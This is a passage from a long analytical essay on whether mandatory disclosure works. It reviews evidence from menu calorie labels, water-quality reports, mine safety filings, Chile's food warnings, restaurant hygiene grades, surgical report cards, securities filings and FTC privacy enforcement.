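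Only the cafeteria study rules out an immediate 1.8% fall. But it measured calories per item, and someone who stops buying a 100 kcal side dish eats less while raising that average. The study also had no control group, because the caterer introduced labels at all its sites at once.

The English results make a large effect on buyers unlikely, but a small one is still possible. People in Britain get around 300 kcal a day from food prepared away from home, so a 1.8% cut would be about 5 kcal a day even if every outlet used labels. Clarke and colleagues think small reductions could still matter across a whole population. But labels may also do harm, since interviews with people in England who have had eating disorders suggest that calorie labels can make recovery harder.

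### What happened to menus

*Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell by 9 kcal (interval 1 to 16 kcal), or 2%, from 445 kcal to 436.

The chains did this by changing which dishes they offered. The dishes they dropped averaged 458 kcal, and the ones they added averaged 434. Dishes that stayed on the menu averaged 437 kcal before the rule and 439 after it, not a significant change, so there is little sign that chains altered their recipes.

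Calorie content fell in some categories and rose in others. Burgers lost 103 kcal (11%) and drinks lost 36 kcal (16%), but sandwiches gained 88 kcal (16%). Items in pubs and bars lost 52 kcal on average, while those at Western-style fast-food chains and takeaways gained 42 kcal. The share of items above 600 kcal, the most that English guidance recommends for a meal, stayed at about 22%.

The average menu item fell by 9 kcal, but the average purchase may have changed by a different amount. Essman and colleagues had no sales figures, so they gave every dish equal weight, however often customers ordered it. Suppose a pub serves four dishes of 500, 600, 800 and 1,100 kcal, and replaces the largest with one of 700 kcal. The menu average falls by 100 kcal, from 750 to 650. If everyone who used to order the largest dish switches to its replacement, the average order falls by 8 kcal when they make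 up 2% of customers and by 160 kcal when they make up 40%.

Drinks also grew from 23% to 26% of menu items, while main dishes shrank from 23% to 18%. The average fell by 21 kcal before adjusting for such shifts and by 9 kcal after. Essman and colleagues suggest that businesses may have deliberately added more low-calorie items, in which case 9 kcal understates the response. But adding ten coffees to a menu lowers the average without reducing the calories in any meal, so the adjusted figure seems the better guide.

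The study had no control group, so the chains might have made these changes without the rule. *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* (Grummon, Petimar and colleagues, 2021) followed 59 American chains from 2012 to 2019, a period that included the start of national labelling. The average item fell from 399 kcal to 388 kcal after labelling began, slightly more than in England. But once the researchers allowed for the trend over time, the estimated fall was only 2 kcal, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. In England, earlier data showed steady menus from 2018 to 2020, which makes an existing trend less likely. However, prices were rising fast in 2022, and a chain could have dropped a large dish to save money.

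As in England, the American chains did not significantly change the calorie content of the dishes they kept. Dishes introduced after labelling had about 113 kcal (roughly 25%) less than those introduced before it. But when Grummon and colleagues excluded items that stayed on the menu for less than a year, the difference shrank to 62 kcal and was no longer statistically significant.

Essman and colleagues consider their result consistent with a larger body of research. In *Mandatory calorie disclosure*, Zlatevska, Neumann and Dubelaar (2018) pooled studies of buyers and sellers and estimated that restaurants cut 15 kcal per menu item. Pooling doesn't remove the problem of missing control groups, though. Namba, Auchincloss and colleagues (2013) did have a control group in *Exploratory Analysis of Fast-Food Chain Restaurant Menus Before and After Implementation*. They compared five American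 fast-food chains subject to local labelling laws with four that were not. Nine chains are too few to settle the question, but in this sample average calories did not change relative to the control chains. The labelled chains did offer a larger share of healthier items.

The English study may also have missed the restaurants that would have changed their menus most. All 78 chains had published calorie counts online before the rule, so the rule mainly moved the counts from a website to the menu. Managers at a chain that had never published its counts might have been more embarrassed by them and done more to reduce them.

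### How accurate the labels are

The English studies of buyers and menus relied mainly on the calorie counts that restaurants state, which are often wrong. Finlay, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector*, sampled 295 items from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes in 2024. A laboratory measured the food's energy content by burning it and recording the heat, a method called bomb calorimetry.

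The law allows a difference of 20% between stated and actual calories. In the main sample of 236 items, 35% fell outside that range, 23% because the label was too high and 11% because it was too low. Pubs did worst, with 46% of their items outside the range, perhaps because their chefs have more freedom in how they cook. The average error in either direction was 99 kcal, so a diner who picks a 600 kcal pie over a 700 kcal pasta may be choosing the dish with more calories.

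Many of these errors cancel out in an average, but labels were still 17 kcal too high on average, which is more than the 9 kcal fall on menus. If chains calculated their figures differently once the rule took effect, the stated average could have fallen by 9 kcal without any change in the food. Finlay and colleagues took their samples two years after the rule began and had no earlier ones to compare, so their results can't show whether this happened.

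Errors are also hard to spot. At each outlet, two researchers picked the item whose calorie figure looked most doubtful, but laboratory tests showed that these figures were about as accurate as the rest. An inspector or journalist who only reads the menu would probably do no better. Official guidance tells enforcement officers to check that labels are present and that businesses used a suitable method, but does not explicitly ask them to test the food. Testing might be affordable for large chains, because the same dish usually had similar energy content in both cities, so one test could cover many branches.

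### Whether firms did more than buyers

With sales figures for each dish, researchers could separate the effects of changes to the menu from those of changes in customers' choices. Suppose a canteen sells only a 700 kcal pie, which 60% of customers buy, and a 400 kcal salad, which the other 40% buy. The average purchase is 580 kcal. The canteen then cuts the pie to 650 kcal, and 10% of customers switch from pie to salad, so each dish has half the sales. The average falls by 55 kcal, to 525. The lighter pie accounts for 30 kcal of that (60% × 50), and the switch to salad for the other 25 (10% × 250).

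The cafeteria data come closest to allowing this comparison because they cover menus and sales at the same sites. Luick and colleagues found no immediate change in purchases when the labels appeared. When the caterer introduced a new menu in July 2022, average calories fell by 4.2 kcal per item offered and 3.8 kcal per item sold. We would expect roughly this result if customers kept choosing as before from a slightly lower-calorie menu. But summer menus may be lower in calories anyway, and Luick and colleagues say they can't attribute the change directly to the labels.

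Calorie labels give only weak support to the claim that disclosure works mainly through firms. The effects on buyers and menus look about the same size in relative terms. Buyers in trials cut calories by 1.8%, and calories on English menus fell by 2%. The evidence for the effect on buyers is much stronger because it comes from randomised studies. The older pooled figures are also close. According to HealthDay's *Menus with calorie counts seem to be paying off*, Zlatevska and colleagues found that buyers ate 27 kcal less per meal. If a meal has two items, the 15 kcal cut per menu item would come to 30 kcal.

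Some American evidence suggests that calorie labels change what buyers choose. Grummon and colleagues found no overall change in menus, but they cite the largest studies of purchases as showing falls of 4% to 6% in calories bought. New, lighter dishes could account for part of those falls, and many studies of this kind lack a comparison group. Even so, the falls are hard to explain if labels work only by changing menus.

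Kalbus and Rinaldi (2025), in *Calorie labelling regulations in England*, argue that menu changes are the more promising route because anyone who orders a lower-calorie dish benefits without having to notice a label, understand it and want to act on it. This could also make the benefits fairer, since Polden and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to notice or use the labels. These are good reasons to want restaurants to change their menus, but they don't show that labels make restaurants do so.

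Restaurants may have had little reason to change their menus, because businesses told Essman, Bishop and colleagues that customers see eating out as a treat and don't look at the calories. The exit survey suggests the businesses were mostly right. A calorie count also gives a chain no obvious target, unlike Chile's food warning labels, which a manufacturer can avoid by getting a product below a set limit.

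Kalbus and Rinaldi suggest encouraging menu changes with a levy based on calories, similar to Britain's levy on sugary drinks, after which manufacturers cut sugar substantially. The levy would not depend on disclosure to change menus, because restaurants would have a financial reason to change a dish even if no customer read its label. It could use the same calorie figures as the labels, but restaurants would have more to gain from understating those figures.

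## How firms change when they must publish

English restaurant chains changed their menus only slightly when they had to print calorie counts, but some other disclosures seem to have had much larger effects on firms. Craswell's small economic model, which accompanies the distinction between static and dynamic effects, helps explain the difference. In the model, disclosure can lead a firm to improve its product even if customers remain badly informed, and a firm may have no reason to improve a product that customers already judge correctly.

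### When improving a product pays

Craswell calls the true quality of a product s. In his main example, s is the probability that the product has no dangerous defect. Buyers can't observe s, so they rely on an estimate, r (for "reputation"). The amount that sellers disclose is d. Buyers' estimates may respond to both real quality and disclosure, so r is a function of s and d.

A static effect requires disclosure (d) to move buyers' estimate of a product's safety (r) closer to its actual safety (s). More disclosure should lower r if buyers think the product is safer than it is, and raise r if they think it is more dangerous. A dynamic effect depends on ∂r/∂s, which is how much buyers' estimate changes for each unit of real change in safety. If ∂r/∂s is 1, a seller who makes a product five percentage points safer sees its reputation improve by five points. If it is lower, the seller gets only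 part of the credit, and disclosure has to raise it toward 1.

In an appendix, Craswell works out how much safety sellers will provide. Let C(s) be the cost of making one unit with safety level s, r the level of safety buyers perceive, and L the loss that a defect causes. Ideally, sellers would add safety until a little more of it cost as much as the loss it prevented, which is where C′(s) = L. In a competitive market they stop where C′(s) = (∂r/∂s) × L, because buyers pay only for the improvement they perceive. If ∂r/∂s is 0.5, sellers stop once extra safety costs half of what it is worth. If it is above 1, buyers overreact to changes in safety and sellers provide too much.

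The second condition can hold even if buyers are wrong about the current level of safety. Suppose a defect costs a buyer $1,000, and a seller can raise the chance of a sound product from 90% to 95% by spending $30 more per unit. The improvement is worth $50 to the buyer (5% of $1,000), so the seller ought to make it, but whether the seller gains depends on what buyers notice.

| What buyers believe | Their estimate before and after | Extra they would pay | Seller's gain after the $30 cost |
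|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 points too pessimistic | 80%, then 85% | $50 | $20 |
| Right at first, but notice only half of any change | 90%, then 92.5% | $25 | −$5 |
| Right about the average, but can't tell sellers apart | 90%, then 90% | $0 | −$30 |

The seller gains by improving when it faces the pessimistic buyers, even though they are wrong both before and after the change. The buyers who know the average exactly don't pay the seller any more for the improvement. Craswell compares them to the buyers in George Akerlof's "market for lemons", who know the average quality of the goods on sale but not the quality of any one seller's. For the buyers who notice half of any change, the improvement would become profitable if a disclosure helped them notice more than 60% of it.

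A disclosure can therefore change how sellers behave even if most readers don't understand it well. Few car buyers could explain how the US government measures miles per gallon, but they can still prefer a car rated at 40 to one rated at 30.

The static and dynamic goals can also conflict. Craswell imagines a rule that puts the same warning about the dangers of sodium on every food package. Some people who had underestimated the risk would learn about it, which would move r toward s. But because every package would carry the warning, shoppers might pay less attention to which brands contain less sodium, and ∂r/∂s would fall. A rule that instead made each company state how its sodium content compared with its rivals' could lead companies to compete to have less, but shoppers might conclude that a "low" sodium food is safer than it is.

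### Pressure from voters, investors and managers

The model covers only buyers, but firms may improve even if no customer ever reads the disclosure. Managers may fear an embarrassing story in the local newspaper or hope to avoid a stricter law. Compiling a figure also forces them to look at it, and comparing it with a rival's may show them that they could do better.

American water suppliers are a good test because their customers can't easily go elsewhere. Since 1999, community water systems have had to issue an annual report that lists the contaminants detected and any violations of federal standards in the previous year. They already had to report violations to their state, so the rule meant that customers would hear about them too.

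In Massachusetts, water suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. Bennear and Olmstead estimate in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that mailing cut large suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years, so the cut would mean about one every three years. The full study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used records from 517 systems between 1990 and 2003.

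Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used national records from 46,900 water systems for 1990 to 2001. Systems serving more than 500 people had to publish their reports, for instance in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide a copy on request. The researchers matched each larger system with a similar smaller one and compared how their health violations changed after the rule. Publication reduced violations by about 39 a year per 1,000 systems, or 33% of the average of 119. The effect lasted until the data ended in 2001, and the researchers found no similar drop when they repeated the analysis with a false, earlier start date for the rule.

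Baker and colleagues conclude that whether suppliers disclosed mattered more than how, because the duty to mail the report had no significant effect when tested separately. That is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts result, which was about mailing. One of their own checks also weakens the conclusion. When they left out systems serving more than 10,000 people, which had to mail their reports as well as publish them, they no longer found an effect in their preferred model. The evidence that disclosure reduced violations is fairly strong, but it doesn't settle whether suppliers would have responded to a newspaper notice alone.

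It is also unclear why suppliers responded. Loss of sales is an unlikely reason, since households drink only about 3% of the water they buy, so a switch to bottled water would hardly hurt the supplier. Bennear and Olmstead first favored political pressure as the explanation. They thought it unlikely that suppliers had learned anything, because suppliers already knew about their own violations. They changed their minds after looking at the national data, where suppliers responded about equally whatever the income, race or politics of the local population. The researchers think this fits poorly with political pressure, and now consider it more likely that operators learned to run their systems better.

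But operators had had these figures for years, so something must have made them start learning from them when their customers got them too. Fear of exposure could explain that, and there is no strong reason to expect that fear to be greater in rich or Democratic counties. The test was also rough, because it used data on whole counties rather than on the people each supplier serves.

Suppliers seem to have responded to having to publish reports that many people would struggle to use. Sri Vedachalam and William Nicholas later analyzed 268 of the reports and found that utilities of all sizes communicated risks poorly, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports*. The Transparency Policy Project says the reports improved little in scope, quality or use over the years. A manager might still worry about a report that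 almost nobody reads, because a single reporter or council member who does read it could cause trouble.

Mine safety disclosures let researchers see more directly who was reacting. In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law that mainly reformed the financial industry. The section required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list serious safety citations in their regular financial reports. American companies also had to announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards.

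All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration posted inspection results on its website, typically within 24 hours, so the new announcements were slower than the website. But few people looked at the site, which ranked about 54,500th in America, and adding up a company's record across all its mines was not easy.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to 151 registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. After the disclosure rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others.

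Christensen and colleagues checked whether large listed companies may have reacted more strongly to the disaster itself. They looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference between the two groups' reactions to it. The groups had also followed similar trends for the previous decade. Inspectors didn't seem to be downgrading serious citations to protect companies, because citations that didn't have to appear in the reports did not increase. Some of the fall in injuries could be due to mines reporting them less completely, but that wouldn't explain why inspectors found fewer violations.

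When a company announced an imminent danger order, its shares lost an average of 0.41%, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the website. Investors' reactions gave managers a reason to improve safety, but they don't prove that managers acted for that reason.

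Coal mines that had to report also produced less per hour worked, which raised their labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This drop in productivity is a reason to believe that safety really improved, since a change in record-keeping alone shouldn't slow production.

### Labels that a firm can escape

Chile requires a warning label only on products whose sugar or calorie concentration exceeds set limits, which gives food companies a clear target that calorie counts don't. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that breakfast cereal companies changed many of their recipes, with products bunching at the limits. Shoppers also switched to products without labels, mainly when the label was on something they had wrongly believed was healthy.

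Craswell's model would predict this bunching. Suppose the limit for sugar is 20 grams per 100 grams. A cereal that goes from 21 grams to 19 loses its label, so buyers react strongly to a small change. One that goes from 40 to 30 is much healthier but keeps the label, and one that goes from 19 to 10 had no label to lose. Because ∂r/∂s is very large at the limit and close to zero everywhere else, companies concentrate their efforts there. A printed number rewards improvement at every level, but only if shoppers notice the number.

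Using a model of how shoppers and companies respond to each other, Barahona and colleagues estimate that the labels gave consumers a benefit worth 1.8% of what they spent, or $1.80 for a family that spends $100 on cereal. The benefit was larger because companies responded as well as shoppers. In the model, labels with the best choice of limits would help consumers about as much as a tax on sugar.

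*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), a later study of more kinds of food, found that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Bunching just below the limit varied greatly between categories, probably because some foods are harder to reformulate than others.

These effects are large compared with those of calorie counts on menus, but some of the recipe changes may be a response to direct regulation rather than to the label. The same law restricted advertising of labeled foods to children and banned their sale in schools, so a company that got a food below the limits avoided those rules as well as the label.

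Manufacturers also removed trans fats from many foods around the time American labels had to list them, and factories reported lower emissions after the Toxics Release Inventory began publishing them by site. Both groups faced other pressures, so it is hard to credit either change to disclosure alone.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, the best-known evidence that disclosure improves firms came from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county began requiring them to display in their windows a grade of A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. They argued that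 diners moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole fall in admissions, so kitchens must have become cleaner.

The study was influential because it measured illness as well as inspection scores, which inspectors might have inflated once a grade depended on them. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated the grades as a success.

Doubts grew when researchers studied other cities. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, examined grading in New York, San Diego and several other places in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and found essentially no benefit. In San Diego, 99% of restaurants got an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade, and a restaurant that already had an A gained nothing by becoming cleaner.

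New York's grades varied more, but diners could learn little about safety from them. Inspectors had wide discretion over how to score a violation, and the form emphasized problems that health experts don't consider the most serious. A kitchen could also be clean one day and dangerous a few days later. Restaurants with a low grade could ask for another inspection and display only the later result. As a result, inspectors spent much of their time revisiting B restaurants that wanted an A, and relatively little on those with a C.

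Ho's results are evidence against New York's restaurant inspections at least as much as against publishing the grades. Craswell points out that if the city instead used the same inspections to close every restaurant without an A, it would close some safe kitchens and leave some dangerous ones open.

When Craswell wrote in 2013, the evidence still looked mixed, with a benefit in Los Angeles and none elsewhere. Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader then re-examined the Los Angeles evidence in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, and the finding of a 20% fall did not hold up.

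They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades. An outbreak like that can easily make grades appear to help. Suppose a region normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises the number to 125 just before grading starts. When admissions return to 100, they have fallen by 20%, even if the grades did nothing. Comparing the region with the rest of California doesn't solve this, because the outbreak was concentrated in the south.

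Ho and his colleagues then applied the same method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, and found the same apparent effect. This is strong evidence that the original estimate measured the end of an outbreak.

The Los Angeles restaurant grades may still have had an effect. People also get food poisoning at home, so hospital admissions are an imprecise measure of restaurant hygiene. If restaurants caused half of all cases and became 10% safer, admissions would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. But Los Angeles can no longer serve as the leading example of disclosure improving health by changing what firms do.

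### Better numbers without better results

A firm that fears a published number can improve the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. The best-known case is heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere and concluded that these report cards raised costs and harmed the sickest patients.

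A fall in deaths among surgeons' patients might show only that surgeons had started turning away the sickest. Dranove and colleagues therefore looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before relative to heart-attack patients in general. Hospitals did more bypass operations, but the extra ones were on healthier patients.

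Adjusting for patients' risk doesn't remove this temptation, because a surgeon can see risks that aren't in the records. Suppose a surgeon has 80 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 severe ones whose records suggest a 10% risk. The state expects 3.6 deaths and, on average, 3.6 occur. But the surgeon can tell that ten of the severe patients really have a 6% risk and the other ten a 14% risk. If the surgeon turns away the riskiest ten, the state expects 2.6 deaths and only 2.2 occur. The surgeon now looks 15% better than expected without becoming more skillful. If those ten patients have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, three of them die instead of 1.4, and total deaths rise from 3.6 to 5.2.

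The study shows how a published death rate can fall while more people die, but it covered only the first few years of report cards. Better risk adjustment could reduce the problem, and patients might gain over time if weak surgeons improved or stopped operating.

Some Massachusetts water systems sampled strategically to avoid violations, according to earlier work by Bennear and others that Baker and colleagues cite. Under the federal bacteria rule at the time, a larger system broke the standard if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A system with 3 positive samples out of 40 had a rate of 7.5%, but 20 more clean samples would lower it to exactly 5% and bring the system into compliance, even if the water was no cleaner. This couldn't be checked in the national study because it would have required paper records from more than 46,000 systems.

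Baker and colleagues could test for another kind of gaming. Suppliers can kill more microbes by adding more disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer. Customers seem to worry more about bacteria, so a supplier might accept more by-products to reduce microbes. By-product violations did not rise as microbial violations fell. However, some suppliers may have switched to disinfectants whose by-products were not regulated until 2002, and the records wouldn't show that.

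Disclosure seems to have changed cigarettes without making them much safer. From the early 1950s, magazines and advertisers in the United States sometimes published each brand's tar and nicotine levels, but at other times advertisers could not mention them. Craswell cites research showing that average levels typically fell when the figures were available and stopped falling when they weren't. Public concern about smoking kept growing throughout, so this is fairly good evidence that the figures themselves had an effect. But machines measured the tar, and the US National Cancer Institute later concluded that smokers of low-tar brands compensated for the lower levels, for instance by inhaling more deeply.

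### Where firms had a reason to respond

These cases are too few and too different to show which features a disclosure must have to change how a firm behaves. Researchers have also studied them partly because good records existed, which may make disclosure look more effective than it usually is. Still, the firms that responded had some circumstances in common.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the moderate success of rating systems to simplicity. Craswell thinks it matters at least as much that the information differs between competitors. The Surgeon General's warning on cigarettes was simpler than a tar rating, but it was identical on every pack, so no company had a reason to advertise it. Companies with low tar ratings did advertise them, spending their own money to spread information the government wanted people to have.

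A mandate can make such advertising more persuasive. Makers of low-fat salad dressing had promoted their products for years, but high-fat dressings lost market share much faster after 1994, when labels became compulsory for every brand. Craswell counts this as a dynamic effect, but it could also be a static one, since shoppers may have chosen differently among dressings already on the shelf.

Publishing a figure also changes a firm's behavior only if the firm expects people who matter to it to react well to a good figure and badly to a poor one. Mining companies could see their investors leaving. But firms don't always want to attract the people who would respond to a good figure. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission considered disclosing how harshly each lender's contract treated borrowers who fell behind. It decided that lenders wouldn't compete to look lenient, because a lenient lender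 might attract the borrowers most likely to default. The commission banned the harshest practices instead.

Someone independent should also check the figure. Government inspectors issued the citations that mining companies had to publish, and a laboratory can easily test the sugar in a packaged cereal. Inspectors also graded New York's restaurants, but their scores were too erratic to be a useful check. In the surgery example, even a perfect audit of the recorded deaths would miss the harm to patients the surgeon turned away, so an auditor would have to look at those patients too.

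## How specialists read on the public's behalf

The fund managers who sold mining shares after a safety order were reading for their clients, and they probably worried the companies more than any member of the public could have. In this intermediary route, a firm publishes a document, and someone with money or a motive reads it and finds a problem. That reader then sells the shares, lowers a rating, writes a story, sues or opens an inquiry, which hurts the firm.

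Reading by specialists helps the public only if the document contains specific information that they can trust and compare with something else. Specialists also need a reason to spend hours on it, and either an audience or some legal power. The harm to the firm also has to exceed what it gains by carrying on as before.

A single specialist who notices a problem in a disclosure can be enough to protect many people, whereas a borrower who notices one protects only himself. If 20 analysts read a report and each has a 10% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Relying on specialists also takes far fewer readers than the informed minority hypothesis, which depends on a sizeable share of buyers. But the 88% assumes that the analysts notice problems independently. If they all run the same software on the report, they will miss the same problems,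 and the chance stays at about 10%.

### Whether company filings helped investors

Researchers have measured this route best for company filings, because share prices reflect investors' daily views. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which covers companies that sell new shares to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then created the SEC and required companies already trading on national exchanges to file audited accounts with it.

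Economists doubted for decades that either law had helped. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, Stigler (1964) compared large new issues of industrial shares from before and after the laws. He followed their prices for five years and adjusted for market-wide movements. The table gives the average price as a percentage of the original offer.

| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
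|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

Stigler gave most weight to the first year after shares were issued, because buyers could later judge a company by its record. He concluded that investors had done little better under the SEC than before it. He suspected that the gap in later years came mainly from shares issued in 1928, whose companies were not yet well established when the Depression began.

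The first-year comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only 84 early issues and 47 later ones, and their prices varied so much that chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 points in either direction. Even if the law had saved buyers a tenth of their money in the first year, the comparison might not have shown it.

Joel Seligman, a legal scholar who defends the disclosure laws, points out that new shares' prices varied much less in the 1950s, with a standard deviation after one year of 24 points, down from 44. Stigler thought this was because fewer young companies were selling shares. But he had written three years earlier that widely spread prices are a sign of ignorance in a market, so the narrower spread could mean that buyers knew more about the shares. The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in Stigler's data and found that the later shares did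 better in all five years, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Even the corrected figures compare two periods separated by a depression and a world war, so they are weak evidence of the law's effect.

George Benston made a similar case against the 1934 act. Many companies had published accounts voluntarily before it, though some had left out their sales. Benston reasoned that the act should have affected the companies that omitted sales most, but he found no sign that investors valued them more highly afterward.

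*The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) used Benston's two groups again but looked at the three days around each earnings announcement. If investors learn something from a report and believe it, the share price should move when the report comes out. The paper found that prices responded more strongly to earnings after the act, and that the increase was larger among companies that had previously withheld their sales. Far fewer other events can affect prices in three days than over the long periods that earlier researchers used.

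The stronger response appeared immediately, but companies began to publish their sales only gradually, so the sales figures were probably not the main cause. Binz and Graham also found a larger effect in the industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more, which suggests that investors paid more attention to accounts when they had better reason to trust them. The two researchers could not say whether the act was worth its costs, because they lacked good data on them.

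Another test comes from the 1964 law, which extended the same duties to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers instead of on an exchange). Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that shares in the most affected companies rose by about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the law's proposal until it took effect, these shares outperformed those of similar listed companies, which already had to disclose, by between 11.5% and 22.1%.

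This is good evidence that investors wanted the information. Greenstone and colleagues think the law led managers to focus more on shareholders' interests. Binz and Graham note another explanation, that better disclosure made it cheaper for companies to raise money. Some of the gain may also have come from insiders who had profited from knowing more than other investors. That part would benefit public shareholders but not the economy as a whole.

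### Few readers and slow prices

Few people open these reports. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) examined server records from 2003 to 2012 for EDGAR, the SEC's public website for filings. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day of filing and the day after. The median for the filing date alone was nine, according to Advisor Perspectives (2018). These counts exclude requests from robots, which rose sharply after 2008 while requests from people stayed flat, according to *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, a trade article about the study.

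Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally don't do fundamental research on shares. But their count of 28 readers per report understates readership, because many professionals get filings through services such as Bloomberg. Even 28 careful readers might be enough, so a better test is whether share prices reflect what the reports contain.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) ran that test on the annual and quarterly reports of American companies from 1995 to 2014. They measured how much each report's wording had changed from the equivalent report a year earlier. One of their measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words and score 0.83. If the second sentence were "We expect weakness in sales", they would share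 two of eight and score 0.25.

Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by these scores. An investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their reports least, and bet against those that had changed them most, would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard measures of risk would predict. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, and fell only over the following months as the bad news emerged.

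Their main example is the medical company Baxter. In its report for 2008, Baxter wrote that it might face additional charges related to its Colleague drug pump. A year later it wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and it mentioned the pump almost three times as often. The share price did not react when Baxter filed the second report in February 2010. It fell by more than 20% around late April and early May, when newspapers reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and that Baxter was recalling its own.

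Cohen and colleagues chose Baxter because it fits their argument, but the pattern held across the market. They also estimate that a reader could have earned more than 22% a year by trading on changes in the section on risks. That is probably too high, because it is the largest of several results for different parts of the reports and is less precise than the result for whole reports.

The mandate made a warning available two months before news of Baxter's recall, but almost nobody used it. The information did reach the price eventually, but that offers little reassurance, because the shares fell on the news of the recall and might have fallen just as far if the company had never changed its report.

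Some investors did notice changes like these. When more of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's report, the share price reacted faster and fell less afterwards. Investors also responded better when the text made comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Financial tables normally show last year's figures beside this year's, but the text around them does not show last year's wording. Requiring companies to mark every change in wording would cost little and help the few people who read closely.

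### Regulators who hold firms to their promises

A privacy policy that no customer opens can still be useful to a regulator. To act against a company for deceiving consumers, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to them, but it doesn't have to find anyone who read the claim and relied on it.

Snapchat said in its privacy policy that it did not track users' location. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Snapchat's Android app was transmitting location data. Snapchat settled the case, which also concerned its claim that messages disappeared, and agreed to 20 years of independent privacy assessments. Few users can have read the sentence about location, but because Snapchat had published it, the commission could compare it with what the app did.

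In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog describe how such cases add up to a body of law. Nearly all end in settlements, so courts have said little about them. But privacy lawyers study the commission's complaints and settlements much as they would court rulings, and advise their clients accordingly. A single case can therefore affect companies that the commission never investigates.

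Deception law is hard to apply to a company that promises little. If lawyers write that an app "may collect certain information to improve our services", the commission will struggle to prove the sentence false. Deception cases may therefore make policies vaguer and less useful to everyone else who reads them. The commission can also allege that a practice is unfair, which doesn't require a broken promise, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the main consequence is a settlement and years of supervision.

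Writing the notice may also change the firm before any regulator reads it. Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, argued this in *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law* (2002). A 1999 law had required American banks to send their customers privacy notices, which critics widely mocked as unreadable. Swire replied that banks had to find out where their customers' data went before they could write the notices, and that some discovered practices they did not want to defend and stopped them. His account is plausible, and he knew the industry well, but he did not measure how often this happened.

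### Letters about stolen data

Breach notification laws let researchers test whether disclosure affects harm itself. California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the United States to require companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. Other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare states that had such a law with states that did not yet.

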